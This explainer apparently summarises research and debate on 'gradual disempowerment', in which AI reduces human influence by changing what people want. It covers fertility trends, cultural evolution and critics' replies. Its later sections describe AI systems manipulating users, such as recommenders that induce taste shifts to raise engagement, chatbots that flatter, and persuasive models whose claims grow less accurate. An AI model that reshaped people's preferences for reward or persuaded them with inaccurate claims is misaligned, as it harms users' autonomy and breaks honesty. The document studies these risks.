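# Gradual Human Disempowerment Through Changed Preferences

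## What does it mean to lose influence through changed preferences?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the concept to describe how artificial intelligence (AI) could displace people without a machine revolt or a coup. One way this could happen is through people's own choices. AI systems could change what is profitable and what people want, and people could then hand over decisions, or have fewer children, because they prefer to.

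Imagine a prosperous country with free elections and no hunger. Households let an AI assistant do their shopping, then choose their pension fund, then read their contracts, because it does these things better than they did. Firms let AI systems set prices and pick suppliers, since firms that insist on human managers lose customers. The town council still votes, but mostly approves what its AI advisory system drafts. Many people spend their evenings with an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and find it kinder than the people they used to go out with. Women have 1.4 children on average. No law requires any of this, and anyone may opt out, but few people do. Two generations later, people live comfortably on dividends and state payments, but they decide very little that matters, and fewer than half as many children are born each year.

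That country has lost both influence and numbers, and either loss could have happened without the other. If the same women had two or three children each, the council would still vote for the drafts. Oil states are a mild real parallel. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government funded by oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and has less reason to listen to them. This holds whether the population is growing or shrinking. Japan's population is shrinking, but its people have kept their influence. It recorded 671,236 births to its nationals in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1899, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Japanese voters still choose the government and Japanese workers still run the economy. A shrinking workforce may even give the remaining workers more bargaining power, as long as employers need them.

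Loss of influence also comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less say over what happens, as in the imagined country. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people might no longer be able to obtain the land, energy and materials they need. The population would then fall through deprivation. It could also fall without deprivation if people chose to have fewer children, even in a country that was getting richer every year.

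### Costs, tastes and norms

Three people in that country have no children. Marta wants a child, but a home with a second bedroom would cost half her pay. Tom could afford a child but prefers travel, his band and quiet weekends. Ines likes children well enough, but none of her friends has any, and she doesn't want to be the only one at home with a baby.

An incentive change is a change in costs, income or options that alters behaviour while tastes stay the same. Marta has undergone one if she would have had a child at the rent her mother paid. A taste change is a change in what a person wants while costs, income and options stay fixed. Tom's case is an example if a man in his position a generation ago, with the same money and choices, would have wanted a family. A norm change is a shift in what the people around someone do or expect, as in Ines's case.

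A rough inequality keeps the cases apart. Suppose that a person has a child when

v + s × p > c

where v is the value she puts on having a child for its own sake, p is the share of her friends who are parents, s is how much their company in parenthood matters to her, and c is everything she would give up, in money and time. Start with v = 10, s = 4, p = 0.75 and c = 12. The left side comes to 13, and she has the child. Now raise c to 14 (Marta), or cut v to 8 (Tom), or cut p to 0 (Ines). Each time the answer turns to no, and a statistician who sees only the missing births cannot tell which number moved.

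Even a successful subsidy would not settle the question. A grant worth 3 leads all three to have a child. Marta gets what she wanted all along. The state has paid Tom to do something he no longer much wants to do, and it will have to keep paying the people who come after him. Ines differs from both because her decision changes p for her friends. If enough of them have children at about the same time, the state could withdraw the grant without births falling. The same feedback can also reduce births. If high rents stop Marta from having a child, her childlessness helps discourage Ines.

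The difference affects how we judge the outcome as well as how it could be corrected. Marta has a complaint by her own standards, but Tom doesn't, so anyone who thinks something went wrong in his case has to object to how he came by his tastes or to the effect on other people, which is harder to argue. Ines and her friends might all prefer a world in which they had children together, but none of them can bring it about alone.

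Real cases are harder to classify. Sarah Harris, a mother in Vermont whom Brian Mann interviewed for NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), said that the cost of raising a child had convinced her to stop at one, and that in another life "I might have had more children." Her case is close to a pure incentive case, but NPR also quotes a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that found young American women "dramatically less likely to want children" than earlier generations. The study lists changed priorities among the reasons, but also better job opportunities and rising costs, so a survey answer about wanting children probably reflects both v and c. Over time, c can also affect v. A woman who spends ten years unable to afford a family may come to feel that she never wanted one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to restricted options.

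Some people are childless for medical reasons rather than because of incentives, tastes or norms. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that research on falling American birth rates should consider the growing medical difficulty of conceiving and bearing children alongside the usual account of shifting preferences. A fertility clinic helps with that difficulty but does nothing for Tom. Small payments may not do much for him either. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College says that if priorities have moved away from childrearing, it is unsurprising that modest family subsidies have had modest effects.

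The same distinction applies to influence. A resident's absence from a council meeting looks the same whether she skips it because it takes an evening and she can read an AI summary instead, because she has stopped caring about the bus routes, or because her neighbours no longer go.

### Counting births

Demographers mostly track births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if her chance of giving birth at each age matched the rate for women of that age in a given year. Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues report in *Births* (2026) that the United States had the following births per 1,000 women in each five-year age group in 2024: 0.2 at ages 10 to 14, then 12.6, 55.8, 89.5, 93.7, 54.3, 12.7, and 1.1 at ages 45 to 49. These add up to 319.9. A woman spends five years in each group, so at these rates 1,000 women would have 1,599.5 children, or about 1.6 each.

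Replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population level without migration, about 2.1 where few children die. It is above 2 because more boys than girls are born (1,045 to 1,000 in the American data) and some girls die before they can have children. A rate of 1.4 is two-thirds of 2.1, so each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. After two generations, births have fallen to about four-ninths of their old level, which is why the maternity wards in the imagined country are half empty.

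Because the total fertility rate is based on a single year's birth rates, it dips when women put off having children, even if they all have them later. Some of this delay is happening in the United States, where birth rates fell for women under 35 and rose for women in their early forties between 2023 and 2024. Completed fertility avoids this problem by counting the children that women born in a given year had by the end of their childbearing years, but it won't be known for women born in 2000 until the late 2040s. Still, delay is unlikely to explain all of the decline. According to NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025), a summary of work by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, recent cohorts in the United States, Canada, Japan and Norway are probably on track for lower completed fertility than women born in the 1970s and 1980s.

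The world fertility rate was 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. Most of that fall therefore came long before anyone had an AI companion. More than two-thirds of people live in countries or areas with rates below 2.1. The rate is under 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. In 13% of countries and areas, most in sub-Saharan Africa, it is 4 or more.

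Newer fertility rates are lower than the ones they replace, or unchanged. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest in a series that starts in 2001, according to Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026). In 2025 the American rate was 1.57, according to Econofact's *How Do Fertility Rates Affect US Fiscal Sustainability?* (2026), and Japan's was 1.14, according to Xinhua. Canada's rate stayed at its record low of 1.26, according to national statistics reported in Alberga's *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low* (2026).

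Researchers disagree about whether the world fertility rate has already fallen below replacement. United Nations demographers expect it to reach 2.1 in 2050. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the rate is already below replacement, and that they expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects. Part of the disagreement may come from how replacement is defined. The replacement rate is above 2.1 where more children die, so a world rate of 2.2 could be closer to replacement than it looks.

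### How wants spread

Cultural evolution is one theory for studying how tastes and norms pass from person to person. It treats beliefs and habits somewhat as biologists treat inherited traits. Its unit is the cultural variant, which is a belief, habit or value that people learn from others and that can spread or die out. The theory needs variation, copying and selection. Variation means that people differ, as when one family thinks two children are plenty and another wants five. People copy their parents (vertical transmission), other people or sources of an older generation, such as teachers and television (oblique transmission), and friends their own age. They also copy selectively, tending to imitate the admired or successful, which researchers call prestige bias. Selection means that some variants are copied more often than others and become common. The common variants aren't necessarily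 good for anybody. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some variants spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses, much as parasites do, though a culture that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them.

### Where the idea came from

Most writing on AI catastrophe has dealt with a sudden loss of control to a machine that outmanoeuvres its makers. A smaller body of work, surveyed by Kulveit and colleagues, deals with failure without a takeover. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the slow evolutionary erosion of humanity's core values as one threat to its future. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow-rolling catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and end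 up with no commercial reason to protect people. The economist Robin Hanson has warned of cultural drift, in which societies lose the feedback that once favoured values good for human welfare.

Christiano, Critch and Russell focused mainly on competition and control, while Bostrom and Hanson focused mainly on values. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues combined these concerns in an argument about the economy, culture and states. Its central idea is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. If AI systems supplied the work, that tendency would weaken.

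### Manipulation, side effects and drift

Someone may intend to change what people want. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of the tobacco industry, which campaigned for decades to influence state policy and cultural attitudes. Its executives wanted people to smoke. A change can also be a commercial side effect. Engineers who tune a video service's recommendations for viewing time want more hours of viewing, but viewers may come away with angrier or more solitary tastes. This is an induced preference shift, a taste change caused by the system that is meant to serve the taste. Preferences can also drift without anyone directing them or selling a product, as they did when Ines's friends became a childless circle.

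These categories overlap in practice. A firm that notices how its recommendations affect people, and keeps making them because they are profitable, has moved some way toward manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues also mention people who are already working, out of self-interest, to reduce the stigma on romantic relationships with AI agents. These people are deliberately trying to change a norm that might have shifted the same way without them.

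Still, intent affects what anyone can do about a change in preferences. A court can punish a company that knowingly deceived its customers, and a regulator can order a firm to change what its system optimises. With drift, there is no one to punish and no setting to adjust. The possibility of drift also makes the disempowerment argument hard to dismiss as a story about villains, since Kulveit and colleagues hold that ordinary incentives would be enough without a deliberate scheme by AI systems or anyone else.

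## How would people lose influence if nobody took it from them?

In the imagined country nobody seized power, and nobody voted to give it away. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen with an argument that has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. One reason is explicit control, which people exercise through votes and purchases. The other is implicit alignment, which lasts as long as institutions need people.
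2. AI systems that replace human work and thought weaken both.
3. A loss of influence in one domain spreads to the others.
4. The loss can become irreversible.

The first premise is about the present, so evidence can count for or against it. The rest are forecasts, and the one about irreversibility is the closest to a plain assumption.

### Do institutions serve people now?

A government that needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers has reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, whatever its ministers think of them. Nurses can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the threat of either can work even in a country without elections.

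Some critics doubt that people have much influence to lose. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Research on American politics gives this doubt some support. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that citizens generally lost when most of them disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. The public may also be getting less able to follow politics, since the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If voters already have so little influence, the decline began earlier than an account that starts from healthy institutions implies. Such an account may also be wrong to assume that the public is still watchful.

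Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, which is compatible with a lot of injustice. Gilens and Page's result may even help their case. If votes did little to keep the American government decent, something else did, plausibly its need for workers and taxpayers. A defender of the paper makes a similar argument in the comments on Tom Davidson's critical commentary, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The defender writes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their people, but only while those people were economically indispensable.

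Being needed has not always protected people. The Soviet government in 1932 and the Chinese government in 1959 depended on their peasants and still let millions of them starve. Needing people gives rulers a motive to look after them, but rulers can misjudge or ignore it. Oil states still suggest that the motive is real. It is unclear how much of people's decent treatment comes from being needed and how much from votes, law or conscience. The more it depends on being needed, the more AI would put at risk.

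### When people no longer earn wages

Employers might stop needing people slowly or all at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can use people, AI systems or both, allows for either. In one case, firms reduce their human share continuously. In the other, firms staffed by people continue until AI production becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry switches to AI. An economy could go through both, with unemployment rising slowly before it jumps. A jump would leave less time to respond, but it would be much harder to overlook.

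Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that they must therefore lose economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied AI workers could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects economic power to end up with a small number of human owners.

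Kulveit replied below the post that property looks secure in Britain and America because a state enforces it, so people who live on investments or benefits depend on the state more than wage earners do. He also pointed out that an institution can collect money in someone's name without giving him any say over it, as His Majesty's Revenue and Customs does with the British king. Another defender added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry.

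The two sides disagree less than it seems about what could happen to most people. In Davidson's future, a large shareholder has influence and Marta, who could barely afford a second bedroom, has hardly any. He finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while owners and AI developers keep theirs. The two sides differ on whether the owners would lose it too. Davidson can't see why a few dozen politicians and executives, with honest AI advisers to warn them, would let that happen. Kulveit thinks the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it, and that an AI system built to serve the institution might do little for that person. Davidson guesses that everyone losing influence, despite AI systems that do what people want, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused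 by AI systems that don't do what people want.

Votes might protect people who own nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A Belgian commenter below Kulveit's later essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues similarly. He expects that if his labour becomes worthless, he will still have dividends and probably welfare payments, and the police will arrest anyone who tries to take his property. He argues that a government that stopped providing welfare or police protection would lose the next election.

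Kulveit again gives the example of the king, who kept his formal powers while they gradually lost their effect. This is a poor historical example of power fading without force. One critic points out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, and that later British kings gave way politely because they knew this. But the same critic adds, as a lesser factor, that aristocrats read commoners such as Voltaire, and that some came to believe they ought to have less power. A voter could change her mind in a similar way while keeping her vote.

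### Culture without human hosts

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. Disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit uses the story to explain why ruinous beliefs used to be self-limiting. The prophecy depended on people to spread it, and it devastated the community that believed it. The Xhosa later recovered and now number more than nine million, but as far as Kulveit knows, nobody still holds the belief.

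Diseases face a similar limit. A pathogen that kills its hosts very quickly has less time to infect others. A pathogen that lives mainly in another species doesn't face this limit in people, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the people it occasionally infects survive. Kulveit thinks culture is about to make a similar shift to non-human hosts.

Until recently, only people produced, spread and consumed culture such as songs and arguments. AI systems now produce it too, and they spread it when a recommendation system picks a video or a chatbot repeats a claim from its training data. They are also starting to consume it, since AI agents read and act on what other AI systems write. A piece of culture could eventually spread from machine to machine with few people in between, and its effect on people would then have little influence on how widely it spread.

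The examples so far are minor. In May 2024 Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, based on an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article as the reason to use an eighth of a cup of glue. AI output can thus return as AI input, but people were still part of this loop, since one wrote the joke and another found the advice funny enough to publicise. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research, also reports that AI is changing how cultural traits arise, spread and prevail, and that people in turn select among AI algorithms. As long as they do, a system risks losing users if it spreads ideas they can see are bad for them.

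Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems could produce and test new variants of harmful habits and ideas much faster than people develop defences against the old ones. Societies do develop such defences, which the paper calls "cultural antibodies", but it takes them decades, as when many learned to distrust cigarette advertising.

People have also always had to get affection from one another. A friend has only so many free evenings and is sometimes tired or annoyed. An AI companion can give as much attention as anyone wants, at any hour, for very little money. This affects values as well as loneliness, because people work out what they care about partly by talking to those close to them. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) uses the term "participation displacement" for AI systems replacing the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people form and test their values.

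People could lose influence without anyone being killed. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures survive, and their members keep up languages, ceremonies and arts, but they live inside a much larger culture and have little influence over its laws, media or fashions. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a culture that AI systems make largely for each other. The comparison fits the result better than the process, because settlers and governments took Indigenous land by force and sent Indigenous children to boarding schools, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no force.

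Critics of the culture argument note that removing a limit on harm doesn't create a tendency to do harm. An example from one exchange of comments is that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds, yet those ideas didn't evolve to destroy the Xhosa and were mostly indifferent to them. Kulveit's essay partly answers this. He expects mass self-destruction less than he expects cultural variants that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them, because those would outcompete the indifferent ones. His examples include the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and should inherit its wealth.

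Davidson expects consumers to keep culture in check because they will still have the money, so producers will have to please them. He also expects that people exploited by AI-made culture will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit answered that Davidson was treating people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely determines them. He observed that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence what billionaires think. Davidson replied that a billionaire who adopted ideas that made him unproductive would soon lose his influence.

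Davidson's mechanism should work against habits that ruin the people who have them, but it does much less about habits that suit each person and add up to a loss for everyone. People who copy the successful would copy both Tom, who travels and plays in his band, and a neighbour whose AI system manages her savings better than she ever did, because both look like they are flourishing.

### From changed tastes to lost power

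The claim that people would lose power because their preferences changed needs more defence than any other part of the argument, since wanting different things doesn't in itself make anyone powerless. The claim rests mainly on reasoning about leverage.

Work is the clearest case. The effect of a bus drivers' strike depends on how much of the service needs drivers and how many of them join. If every route needs drivers and 80% of them strike, about 80% of the service stops. If the city automates nine routes in ten, the same turnout stops about 8%. If the drivers have also lost interest in their union and only 40% would strike, about 4% stops.

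In this example, automation reduces the drivers' influence far more than the change in tastes does. But if the drivers had lost interest earlier, while r was still 1, their strike would have stopped only 40% of the buses, perhaps too few to win a contract that limited automation. Tastes matter most while people can still use their leverage to preserve it. In 2023, for example, the Writers Guild of America used Hollywood writers' leverage to fight for rules on AI.

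Voting works in much the same way. A council checks its AI system's draft bus timetable if it expects voters to complain. If residents stop caring about the buses, or trust the draft, the councillors have little reason to read it. The residents can still vote, but the councillors no longer have to consider what would anger them.

Few people can put pressure on a government or a large firm alone. Unions, churches and parents' associations turn private complaints into joint demands, and people usually join them for company as much as for politics. Someone who stops going because she prefers the company of an AI also loses touch with people she might have acted with, and so loses influence without deciding to give it up.

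Having fewer children would reduce people's influence more slowly and less certainly. Fewer births mean fewer workers and voters a generation later. A labour shortage can strengthen the remaining workers, as it might in Japan, but if AI systems can fill the gap, it instead gives employers another reason to automate. Parents may also have a more personal stake in what schools teach and in what the country will be like in fifty years, though plenty of childless people care about both. Low fertility would therefore make it somewhat easier for people to lose influence, but they could lose it without low fertility.

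### Would people push back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect influence lost in one domain to weaken people in the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and changes in culture alter how people spend and vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests one way this could start. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work expresses different values, economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people value. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that evolution could come to act on human-AI pairs as units. The present evidence it cites is more modest: chatbots that flatter or manipulate their users, and signs that people's language is becoming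 more uniform.

Davidson asks why the three domains, which now support one another in serving people, wouldn't keep doing so. A co-author of the paper answered that close coupling could as easily carry all of them in the wrong direction. That is a fair reply, but close coupling alone doesn't predict decline, because something has to push one domain off course first.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes the fullest case for resistance. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. People opposed to AI have already gone on strike and on hunger strike, and some have tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the European Union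 protects workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls deployment and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI produce a reaction strong enough to redirect AI.

Jedlička is right that the scenario needs more conflict, but it is unclear whether conflict would save people's influence. He grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacks. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so strikes lose force as AI replaces more work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces, which would make a revolt harder to win.

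Changed preferences also weaken the motive to resist. Jedlička relies partly on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. A translator who loses her job to an AI system is likely to feel that urge, but a man who prefers to spend the evening with his AI companion has no reason to, because he is doing what he wants. Jedlička allows for this, expecting some people to rebel and others to come to regard intimacy with AI as normal. He also concedes that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out.

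Sahoo goes further and calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work, but a culture that changes what they want also changes the standards they would use to object. That is possible, but it is hard to test, because we would see a contented public whether AI had captured its values or nothing was wrong.

Cowen is confident for a different reason. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite in this way. He sees no argument that AI systems would collude against people, least of all across borders, and expects rival systems and many human owners to restrain one another. But the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. Orangutans lose their forests to palm-oil growers who compete fiercely with one another. Competition protects workers and customers because rival firms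 want their labour or money, and it gives firms no reason to look after them once firms want neither.

### Could people take it back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, a driver who skips ten union meetings can still go to the eleventh. The paper therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it.

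Sahoo's earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), describes how people could lose the means to influence decisions. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement because it sees it as a costly bottleneck, people get less practice, until they lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI systems' decisions, even though they can still vote. In the imagined country, after twenty years of AI drafts, no clerk would know how to cost a bus contract, and a councillor who distrusted the figures could only ask another AI system. Sahoo treats this loss as irreversible, but clerks can relearn the skill, and a rival firm's AI system might be a good check.

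Davidson thinks a gradual loss of influence would be easier to stop than a coup, because people could study it while it happened and use AI to help them stop it, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. The co-author who answered him expects leaders to see the problem and accept it anyway. A ruler might settle for a century of wealth and power, after which his AI system could do anything with his domain. Each ruler who took such a deal would gain a short-term advantage, which would push the others to do the same.

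In another reply in that discussion, a commenter asked why leaders would listen to good AI advisers when they so often choose bad human ones. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might be less likely to give enough warning when the danger was a future much worse than it could have been, rather than everyone's death. The imagined country faces the first danger. Its people are comfortable and have what they say they want, so an adviser who judged by their stated wishes would find no emergency to report.

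## How can AI systems change what people want, and do they?

A company that profits from satisfying people can change their wishes to ones that are cheaper to satisfy, instead of serving the wishes they already have. Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or songs to offer people next. They show most clearly how such an induced preference shift works, because engineers usually judge them by a single number, such as minutes watched.

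### Why changing a taste can pay

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models a viewer's tastes as a list of numbers, u. We can think of each number as her liking for one feature of a video, such as music or anger. A second list, x, gives the amount of each feature in a particular video. Her engagement with the video is u · x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If she rates music at 3 and anger at −1, her engagement with a video that has two units of music and one of anger is (3 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 5.

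At each step, the system offers a viewer a selection, she picks something, and her tastes shift slightly in response to the offer. Engagement at time t is u_t · x_t, where u_t represents her tastes and x_t represents the selection. This score doesn't depend on how her tastes formed, so a system could replace them entirely and still score well as long as she kept watching.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to any AI system that acts repeatedly on a person's behalf. In its model, s is the situation and θ is whatever in the person's mind affects her judgements, including her tastes. When the system takes an action, a, that action and the current s and θ determine how likely each possible next s and θ is. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next situation, so the same action in the same situation can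 earn a different reward from a person with different tastes. In the standard model of a decision-making machine, R is fixed and the machine can increase its reward only by changing the situation, but here it can also do so by changing θ, for example by changing the person's tastes.

Suppose Tom uses a video app. He likes concert clips and watches them for 30 minutes a session. If he liked celebrity feuds, he would watch clips about them for 60 minutes. The app can give him that taste by showing him feuds for one session, which he abandons after 10 minutes. A system that maximises viewing time only in the present session would show concerts every time, because 30 minutes is more than 10, and would get 10 × 30 = 300 minutes over ten sessions. A system that maximises the ten-session total would show feuds from the start and get 10 + 9 × 60 = 550 minutes.

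Over H sessions, leaving Tom alone yields 30H minutes of viewing, and changing him yields 60H − 50. After two sessions, changing him is already ahead, by 70 minutes to 60. A smaller gain would also eventually outweigh the initial loss, because the loss happens once and the gain recurs in every later session. Even if the change took fifty sessions with no viewing and raised Tom's viewing only from 30 minutes to 31, it would break even after 1,500 more sessions. The 2024 paper proves a general version of this for a person who has two possible tastes and cannot return from the second to the first. If the new taste yields a higher long-run average reward than anything possible under the old one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always induce it.

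The 2022 paper tested the idea on simulated viewers with two recommenders, one that maximised engagement over a long period and a short-sighted one that maximised it step by step. The long-term system achieved more total engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same viewing by the viewers' original tastes, the long-term system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. The long-term system had moved most viewers into one small region of taste, far from where they began. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The researchers had designed the simulation so that some tastes produced more engagement than others. It therefore shows that an incentive to shift tastes can have this effect, but not how often real apps have that incentive.

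### Which Tom does the scoring?

Suppose that the old Tom would always give up on feuds after 10 minutes, while the new Tom always watches for 60. Whether the app has done well by him depends on which of his tastes we use:

| Taste used to score all ten sessions | Minutes if the app leaves Tom alone | Minutes if the app changes him |
|---|---|---|
| The taste he starts with | 300 | 100 |
| The taste he has at each session | 300 | 550 |
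| The taste he ends with | 300 | 600 |

Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement match the middle row. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the bottom row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

The top row looks safest and would protect Tom's concerts, but it would also hold people to tastes they might be better off losing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would later have come to doubt them. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his first wish would push him into that life and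 keep him there.

The mathematics cannot determine which taste should count. In another of the 2024 paper's examples, a system can turn Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, into a believer. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video and gains 100 for each later one, so it has a net gain by the third. This looks like manipulation, but the same numbers could describe a music teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the rest. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which taste should count, and finds that each either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does best by doing nothing.

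### How it can happen without planning

A company that uses only short-sighted systems can still have this problem if it selects them by their long-term results. Suppose engineers make twenty versions of Tom's app by small random changes. Nineteen show people what they currently like, and so does the other, except that a fault fills each new user's first session with feuds. If the engineers compare the versions after one session, the faulty one averages 10 minutes and they delete it. If they compare them after ten sessions, it averages 55 minutes against 30 for the others, so they keep it and build the next round of versions from it. The process changes Tom's taste, although no person or program in it planned or detected the change.

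Population-based training runs many copies of an AI learning system side by side and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested whether learners would raise their scores only in the intended way or also by changing the conditions they would face later, such as which users they would have. It found that population-based training could lead to high rates of failure, meaning that learners changed those conditions. The incentive to do so had not affected their behaviour until selection among copies rewarded the results.

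Longer tests can also filter out bad influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a version of a system that relies on such headlines does well in a one-day test but badly in a six-month one. According to the 2024 paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A long test therefore tends to remove influence that users come to resent but keep influence that they come to like. The influence they come to like matters more for gradual disempowerment, because users who like what has happened to them don't complain or leave.

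### From one user to a culture

AI can also change what people want by changing the culture they learn from. Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture* (2023), argue that intelligent machines alter the three processes behind cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. Machines add variation when they produce new pictures, stories or game strategies. Chatbots take part in transmission when people pick up ideas and habits from them. Recommenders affect selection because a song they show to millions is more likely to be copied than one they rarely show.

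Even a small effect on each person could matter for a culture. Friends, preachers and advertisers push people in many directions, so much of their influence cancels out, but a popular AI model may push all its users the same way. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026 reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Changing the preferences of one in a hundred of those 1.2 billion users would affect 12 million people.

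If AI systems are changing what people want, people should be moving towards the systems' views and habits and becoming more like one another. Researchers have looked for both changes, though they have studied opinions and word choice much more than tastes.

### How far can a chatbot move opinions?

A chatbot can shift people's opinions considerably in a conversation designed to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The most effective standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted ratings by 11.8 points relative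 to a control group. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

The chatbots seem to have worked mainly by changing beliefs. They persuaded best when instructed to supply facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who turns against a new railway because a chatbot gave her a false cost estimate may still want the same things from trains and taxes as she did before.

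AI systems also persuade better than people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers paid one group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, to prepare. The AI systems beat these debaters by 4.6 points. The systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, without requiring special insight into the other person.

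AI may also get people to act without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that raised support for a petition the most weren't reliably the ones that got people to sign it. Opinion surveys could therefore miss some of AI's influence on behaviour, and signature counts could exaggerate how many people had come to care about the issue.

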